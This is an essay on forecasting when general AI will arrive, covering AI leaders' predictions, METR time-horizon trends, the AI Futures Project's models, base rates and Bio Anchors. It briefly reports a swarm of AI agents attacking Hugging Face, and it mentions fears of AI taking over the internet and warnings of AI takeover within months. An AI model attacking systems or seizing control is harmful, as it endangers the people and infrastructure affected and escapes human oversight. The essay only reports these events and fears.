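In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The deadline for that prediction is the end of 2027. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He was worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing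 AI models. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain".

Altman predicted that OpenAI would have a system he considers AGI by the end of December 2026. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but the wording of the prediction lets Altman decide whether a system qualifies. In September, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia were already claiming that AGI had arrived. Legg called those claims premature.

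Other prominent researchers expect a longer wait. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, puts AGI a decade away because he thinks current agents are not close to general capability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also put human-level AI about a decade away, and he regards large language models as a dead end. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, shares Hassabis's January definition and doesn't expect AGI this decade. At the start of 2026, Karpathy's date roughly matched the far end of Hassabis's range, so most of the difference between their forecasts arose during the year.

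### Five predictions that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five public predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true. That was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so the 20% success rate doesn't describe AI leaders in general. It checks its verdicts with two AI models, including Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The table lists the four predictions that failed and a goal that OpenAI set for itself.

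| Prediction | Deadline | Who graded it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | AI Forecast Ledger | Missed |
| Musk, December 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger | Missed |
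| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI | Met |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because the technology would "do better than radiologists" within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. This shows that his career advice was bad, but his prediction was about how well deep learning would perform, which a count of radiologists doesn't measure. A hospital might keep its radiologists even if software read scans better than they did, for example because they also advise other doctors and take legal responsibility.

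Musk thought it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. He didn't specify a test, but at that point AI was plainly worse than skilled people at many kinds of work. He later moved the date to the end of 2026, provided that xAI could build enough infrastructure.

Altman wrote on his blog that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes this almost impossible to disprove, but his own later account suggests that not much had changed by the end of 2025. Business Standard reports that in December 2026 he said people were using models for some coding at the start of the year, but that building entire applications with them wasn't yet mainstream.

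Amodei said that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He didn't specify whose code. At Anthropic, where the prediction was perhaps most likely to come true, Claude was writing more than 90% of merged code by November 2026. Even there, reaching the 90% he expected within six months took up to twenty. If the timeline of his January 2025 prediction were extended by the same factor, its deadline would move from the end of 2027 to about the end of 2034, though one late prediction is a weak basis for this adjustment.

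OpenAI's goal was an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and Altman warned when he announced it that the company might "totally fail". On September 6, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal and graded the result, so outsiders would need its test data to confirm the success. A company can also direct its staff and chips towards a goal like this, which makes it easier to predict than general AI.

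### What insiders can see

At the start of 2025, many outsiders wondered whether AI progress was tailing off. Hassabis says Google DeepMind never doubted that progress would continue, because its internal results kept improving. Kantrowitz (2026), who asked him about that period in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, accepted that later progress had settled the question for now. People with access to the internal results were right about the following year when many outsiders were unsure.

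In April 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made two claims that need very different amounts of evidence. He told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. He also said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models could go, and that they would lead to AGI. Seeing an unreleased model is good evidence for the first claim, but it can't rule out further obstacles before AGI.

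Hassabis, who has similar access at Google, thought in January that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as a way for models to keep learning after training. If internal results were enough to answer the question, he and Brockman would probably agree. Their disagreement suggests that private information helps most in predicting the next few releases, and that leaders also have to rely on judgment to predict anything later.

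Some of this private information may soon become public. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Outsiders could then check whether progress has sped up as much as the company's leaders claim.

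### Reasons to discount what they say

Investors who value OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars are betting on much more than its current sales. DT Next's *High-wire act* reported in April 2026 that the company had raised more than $122 billion in a year and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Altman called OpenAI's next models the smartest thing humanity knows of while on stage at an Amazon conference, where OpenAI and Amazon were announcing an expanded partnership.

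Leaders also want to influence policy. In May, Hassabis told an audience at Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and in the same week he estimated that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030. He later told Axios that he had chosen provocative terms partly to make governments and economists act. That doesn't mean he also exaggerated his date, and he told Semafor that he wanted to be "authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". It makes sense to discount the phrase more heavily than the estimate.

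Some of their statements conflict with their commercial interests. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman said in November that society should limit how much smarter than people AI can become. Either measure could reduce their companies' sales. Hassabis has called AI "a bit overhyped" in the short run, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. These statements deserve more weight than a sales pitch, although strict rules can also protect large companies from new rivals. If Amodei gets the slowdown he wants, AI may also miss his predicted dates for a reason unrelated to his technical judgment.

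Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if investors think those models are a dead end.

Even with no money at stake, the people who run AI companies would tend to expect general AI early, because people who thought it was a century away would be less likely to spend their careers trying to build it. A book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded Legg in 2001, nine years before he co-founded DeepMind, as he recalls in IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He gave even odds of general AI by 2028 on his blog in 2011, long before today's models existed.

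Looking at how each leader's forecast changes can reduce this bias. In December 2025, Hassabis was already committed to building AGI, so commitment alone doesn't explain why he moved his date in 2026. The change, excluding any part due to the new definition, is therefore more informative than the date itself.

On the same reasoning, Legg's unchanged 50% is also informative. Suppose that in 2011 he had given general AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. If it hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, its chance of arriving by the end of 2028 would have fallen to 10 out of the remaining 60, or 17%. To stay at 50%, he would need to see evidence with a likelihood ratio of five or switch to an easier milestone.

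### Several leaders reading one trend

If Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all say that general AI is close, their agreement is probably weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. Their companies use similar methods and chips and hire from one another, so each leader is probably looking at much the same trend.

Suppose the trend inside AI companies has a 0.8 probability of looking steep if general AI will arrive before the end of 2030, and a 0.5 probability if it won't. A leader who sees a steep trend has a 0.9 chance of saying general AI will arrive "soon". One who sees a flatter trend still has a 0.3 chance of saying so, because of the incentives above. The probability that a leader says "soon" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if general AI will arrive by then, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.78 / 0.60 = 1.3.

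| What a reader hears | Likelihood ratio | Probability of general AI before the end of 2030, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One leader says "soon" | 1.30 | 25% |
| Three leaders say so, all reading the same trend | 1.56 | 28% |
| A hundred leaders say so, all reading the same trend | 1.60 | 29% |
| Three leaders say so, wrongly counted as independent | 2.20 | 35% |

With these inputs, no number of leaders can raise the probability above 29%, because they can only convince the reader that the trend is steep, and seeing the trend directly would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The second and third leaders mainly help rule out exaggeration by the first.

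Outside forecasters can share evidence in the same way. In *AI #194* (November 2026), thezvi reported that many people had changed their timelines after a single report from the evaluation group METR on how fast AI research was accelerating. Kokotajlo's baseline forecast became an intelligence explosion in 2027, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. thezvi thought that people had updated too much, partly because some were catching up on earlier evidence. Someone who has already adjusted a forecast for METR's report shouldn't adjust it again because other people changed their forecasts in response to the same report.

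### Predictions that can be scored

thezvi also warns against treating people as discredited if they gave early dates a real chance and those dates pass uneventfully. How much trust they should lose depends on the probabilities they gave. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives general AI a 60% chance by the end of 2027 while the other gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the first gave that outcome 40% and the second 90%, so the first forecaster's share of the reader's trust falls from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. A forecaster who had been certain would lose all of it. Altman and Amodei rarely attach probabilities to their dates, so a reader can't tell how much trust they should lose if they are wrong.

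Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was useful, even though it came true late, because it specified a quantity and a deadline. If it had also specified a company and an agreed way of counting, anyone with the data could have scored it. His claim that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by the end of 2027 is much harder to settle, because people will disagree about which things count.

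Legg and Hassabis have both proposed tests that would make their forecasts easier to check. Legg would first test a system on the full range of ordinary cognitive tasks. If it passed, teams with access to every detail of the system would spend months looking for something it couldn't do, and it would count as minimal AGI only if they failed. Hassabis would train a system on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, 2026). Researchers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data, but the result would be much harder to dispute than a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

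## How do forecasters turn capability trends into a date?

Altman and Amodei rarely explain how they arrive at their dates. Forecasters who publish their reasoning mostly follow the same four steps:

1. Choose a measure of AI progress.
2. Fit a curve to its growth so far.
3. Choose the level that will count as arrival.
4. Extend the curve until it reaches that level.

Larsen applied these steps to revenue. The AI Futures Project prefers to measure what AI can do, and in April 2026 it considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

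### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes on a task that takes a programmer all day.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can mark automatically. It has people with the relevant skills do them and records how long they take. Then it runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

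P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve, so b must be about 0.59, and h and b together determine the rest of the curve.

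| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 2,000 hours | 5% |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond nearly all the tasks METR had at the time, so they are extrapolations from the formula, not observations.

METR justifies measuring tasks by how long they take people by pointing out that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one, and tasks that take people longer usually require more actions.

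### From 12 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster decides that AI will have arrived when its 50% horizon reaches a working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, that would take log₂(2,000 / 12) = 7.4 doublings. METR (2026) gives different doubling times depending on how far back the trend goes.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Years from February 2026 | Date |
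|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | September 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.0 | January 2030 |

The choice of starting year therefore moves the date by more than two years. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecast that the fast recent pace of progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes that pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. Developers were devoting a growing share of their computing power to it, and that share can't keep growing forever.

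The trend hadn't slowed by November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's newest figures give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in April 2028.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the low end gives a date of March 2029 and the high end gives November 2027. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a warning from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

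The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and updated its testing software. The models were the same, but METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which would bring the 2,000-hour date forward by eight months.

### What length of task, and how reliably?

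No particular time horizon corresponds to general AI. An AI that can complete year-long software projects might still be unable to run a sales team. Forecasters have to guess the required horizon even for an automated coder, which is a much narrower target. Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years, and in April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The next table starts from Opus 4.6's two horizons and uses a doubling time of 131 days throughout.

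| Length of task that counts as arrival | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | April 2029 | July 2030 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | August 2030 | November 2031 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds over 14 months in every row. Requiring 99% would add four years, because on the fitted curve Opus 4.6 is that reliable only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. (METR's data can't support such an exact reading, since a few faulty tasks would distort it.)

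How reliable an AI needs to be depends on how easily someone can check its work. If a company can test a program automatically, it can let a model with a 50% success rate try three times and keep a version that works. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. A company gets only one attempt at a legal negotiation, so it can't use this method there.

### Doublings that get shorter

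Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 70 minutes, and it would take 10.7 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At a constant four months per doubling, which is Kokotajlo's estimate, that would happen in September 2029. In April, his median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, which is earlier because he expects the doublings to speed up.

There is a reasonable argument that an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, will double faster as it grows. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. An AI that could do everything people can do would also have no longest task, at least compared with people, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant.

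The model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

The critic titotal pointed out in 2025 that a curve like this makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 22 months. Starting from 43 seconds, a thousandth as long, adds only 12 months, whereas it would add 40 months if the doubling time stayed constant at four months. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumption about acceleration, and titotal thought the evidence for it was thin.

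The Project has since accepted much of this. It published a new model in December 2025, and in August 2026 it listed disagreement about acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. Co-author Eli Lifland says he never fully trusted the first model. When that model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder, he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found. He now thinks 2030 looks closer.

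### Do METR's tasks resemble real work?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial and that it timed too few people, too many of whom came from its own circle. METR acknowledges the first problem. Its original tasks involve no other agents, few of them limit resources or punish mistakes, and they leave little room for judgment because a computer must be able to score them.

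Errors in the human timings would affect the forecast more if they grew with task length. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be correct and the date would move by only one doubling time. If the testers were slow mainly on long tasks, the doubling time would be wrong too. Suppose they matched professionals on one-minute tasks but took ten times as long on eight-hour tasks. Measured growth from one minute to eight hours would really be growth from one minute to 48 minutes, which is 5.6 doublings instead of 8.9. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then really be about 209 days.

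Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubt that the time a task takes a human is a good measure of its difficulty for an AI, and they consider it misguided to use METR's graph to predict what future AI will be able to do. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person minutes and a calculator almost no time. METR found that human time predicts AI success on the tasks it tested, which answers the objection well for those tasks but can't show that the relationship holds for work that nobody has turned into a test.

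In the discussion of Schubert's essay, the commenter Matrice Jacobine answered both criticisms by saying that other organisations had found a doubling time of about four months using different tasks. Bouchard replied that one of these studies had copied METR's method, so it couldn't be used to answer objections to that method. Another, from the MIT research group FutureTech, put all the information a model needed into its instructions, which rarely happens in real jobs. Jacobine pointed out that the first study had used its own tasks and human testers.

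Jacobine's reply is a good answer to the complaint about METR's choice of testers, because a different group of people is unlikely to produce the same growth rate by accident. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about artificial tasks, because the other studies use them too. The studies also agree more closely on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are. Horizons based on the WeirdML benchmark have doubled about every five months, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's.

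Fast growth on METR's artificial tasks is at least some evidence that general AI is near, because a model that can't finish a tidy eight-hour task has little chance with a messy one. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that METR's graph shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

AI companies have now published figures for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a codebase can be up to ten times as fast as a skilled newcomer, but the gaps Naam found are much larger. If real-work horizons doubled every 131 days, a 33-fold gap would delay the date by nearly two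 years.

Naam also thinks that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. The figures in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) support him only in part. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these rates gives rough horizons for each month:

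| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely grew. These are rough estimates from two success rates per month, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of tasks used to estimate them. But they suggest that OpenAI's agents got much better at hard tasks while still failing fairly often at easy ones. A forecaster who thinks general AI has to be reliable should therefore expect it later than one who thinks people will check its work.

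### When models outgrow the test

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which is why the upper end of the interval around its estimated horizon was so high.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update that uses much longer tasks. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is its 50% horizon, it fits the earlier trend well. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings, or one about every four months. Extrapolating from Astra at 131 days per doubling gives 2,000 hours in September 2028, the same month as extrapolating from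 Opus 4.6.

METR also added tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but checking whether a research direction was a good choice may take months.

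In one case, extrapolation gave a date that was years too late. A team measured time horizons for models answering without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, this test also ran out of hard tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes and can't be more exact because Astra solved nearly everything.

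METR has proposed a measure that wouldn't run out in this way, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved meaningful ones. Budgets have no upper limit, so the measure could keep working as models improve, but six models on one task are too few to extrapolate from.

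### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's ECI deals with the same problem by combining easy and hard benchmarks. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a constant a for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all these values together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. Under the formula, scores rise more slowly once a benchmark has become too easy. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, raising C from 150 to 160 raises the score from 73% to 88%, but raising C by another 10 points adds only 7 percentage points. Epoch would then rely more on harder benchmarks to tell strong models apart.

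Epoch set the size of an ECI point by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to using any such scale to judge how fast AI is improving. Nobody can show that going from 150 to 155 is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 165, whereas an extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of heating. The ECI's steady rise of about 15 points a year therefore doesn't establish that capability is growing steadily.

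The index also has no score that means "general AI", so a forecaster has to convert its scores into another measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, that makes three doublings a year, or one every four months. This matches METR's trend because the rule comes from the models METR tested. The conversion is useful for models METR hasn't tested, but it can't independently confirm METR's dates.

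### Extrapolating the speed-up of programmers

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't require choosing a time horizon for the automated coder. One uses revenue, and the other, which the project's members prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the Project tracks uplift minus 1, the extra work that AI makes possible. It assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

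u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time. If the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, it arrives after

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for AI's extra contribution (the uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The extra contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

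The forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift, and measurements of it differ widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and METR thought its figures were too low. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, which Kokotajlo suspects is an overestimate.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to automated coder | Date |
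|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The threshold for arrival matters less for uplift than for time horizons. Raising it from an uplift of 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by only about four months. For time horizons, Kokotajlo's two thresholds alone, one year and three years, are reached more than six months apart at his doubling time, and people disagree about whether any finite horizon is long enough.

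But nobody can measure uplift as directly as success on a test. Either programmers estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, or researchers run an experiment in which some people work without it. The exponential assumption also rests on only seven months of Anthropic's survey results.

### The full model and its authors' judgment

The formula for uplift uses a fixed doubling time, although automating research should itself speed up progress. The Project's full model simulates this feedback. It starts with effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Companies add computing power by building data centres, while researchers and their AI tools make the software more efficient. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the ECI of new AI models by a fixed number of points. These more capable models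 then do more of the coding and research, so the software improves faster.

The model treats the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve, so uplift grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as the automated coder gets closer. The simulation also allows for slower growth in computing power or slower hiring. In August the Project began accounting for the time needed to train a new AI model before better software can have its full effect, which made very rapid progress after the automated coder less likely.

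Each member of the Project chooses a range for every uncertain quantity. A computer runs the simulation many times with values from those ranges and counts how often the automated coder exists by each date. Each member also decides how much weight to give the dates derived from time horizons, revenue and uplift.

Forecasters then adjust the result by hand. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's reliability and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Lifland moved his date later because good training data might run short and the model might contain unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier, partly because events had unfolded at about three quarters of the pace described in *AI 2027*.

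The three methods that gave Kokotajlo similar dates all relied on the same simulation and on inputs he had chosen himself. A reasonable person could set the required time horizon, at 80% success, anywhere from a month to three years. That is a 36-fold difference, which would take 21 months to cover at his doubling time. He says he guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, but someone who already expects the automated coder in 2028 may find inputs that lead to 2028 more plausible.

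The Project admits that its members may have done this subconsciously. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift formula's results before setting his uplift inputs. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if three groups had each used one method without knowing the others' dates.

### From 2032 to 2027 in a year

In the Project's update of April 2, 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's newer data, the growing popularity of coding agents, and repeated predictions of even earlier dates by researchers they respect at AI companies. The August update changed little.

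The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes the Project's new forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. All the Project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder, will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median was around 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

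Forecasters can arrive at a much earlier date if they expect progress to keep accelerating. Suppose building a superhuman AI researcher requires as much further progress as companies would have made in four years at their old pace. At twice that pace, it takes two years. If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every year, it takes 15 months.

METR is very uncertain about its estimate, though, and wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. In the same example, the two ends of that range give 3.1 years and 1.3 years, even without further acceleration. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from the published report because it considered the data commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agrees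 that the public debate needs far more concrete evidence.

thezvi puts the superhuman AI researcher's chance of arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Someone who gave AI able to do all white-collar work a 20% chance of arriving before 2028, and who now gives it 50%, has to consider the new evidence four times as likely if that forecast is right as if it is wrong.

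## What do base rates, brain comparisons and markets add?

Forecasters who extend capability trends have to revise their dates when the measurements change, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026. Other methods depend much less on the newest AI models. A forecaster can start from how long people have been trying to build general AI, or from how much computing a human brain does. A forecaster can also use bond prices, which may show what investors expect, or the forecasting platform Metaculus, which combines the guesses of nearly two thousand volunteers.

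### Seventy years of trying

Researchers have been trying to build general AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely someone should consider success if they know little more than that. He defined general AI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. His framework treats each calendar year as a trial with the same, unknown chance of success, according to Epoch AI's guide to it.

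The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation. If every possible rate of success is equally plausible at the start, then after n failures and no successes

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (n + 2)

For general AI, this starting point is far too optimistic. The rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, f:

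chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (n + 1/f)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. A more sensible f might be based on how often researchers have reached similarly ambitious goals in science and engineering. After n years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1/f − 1). By the end of 2026, researchers had failed for 70 years, so n is 70.

| Chance in the first year | In 2027 | Before the end of 2030 | Before the end of 2100 |
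|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 5.3% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% |

Unless f is high, seventy failures lower the yearly chance only slightly. If it started at 1 in 300, it has fallen to 1 in 370. The forecast therefore depends mostly on f, and we can't work out what f should be from the history of AI.

Calendar years are also a poor unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2026 than in 1966, with vastly more computing power. So Davidson also counted trials in researcher-years and in computing power. Suppose f is 1 in 300, a trial is the research effort of an average past year, and the next four years bring as much effort as the past seventy. The chance of general AI before the end of 2030 then rises from 1.1% to 16%.

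In *Report on semi-informative priors*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of general AI by 2036 at about 8%, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, the central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

These figures leave out nearly everything we know about actual AI systems, so they make more sense as a starting point than as a forecast. To get from 1.1% to even odds of general AI before the end of 2030, a forecaster needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 90. Starting from Laplace's 5.3%, a ratio of 18 is enough. Such ratios aren't absurd, because a program that writes most of an AI company's code would be surprising in a randomly chosen year of a search that was still a century from success.

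### The computing power of a brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote a report known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computing power would be needed to train an AI that could transform the world, and when someone could afford it. Her median estimate was around 2052.

Cotra based her estimates of the computing needed to train general AI on biology. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so training an AI might take 10^24 calculations if it learned as efficiently as a person. If developers instead had to repeat all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, they would need about 10^41. She gave most weight to figures between these two, which she derived by estimating the calculations needed to train an artificial neural network comparable to a brain. Training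 GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23.

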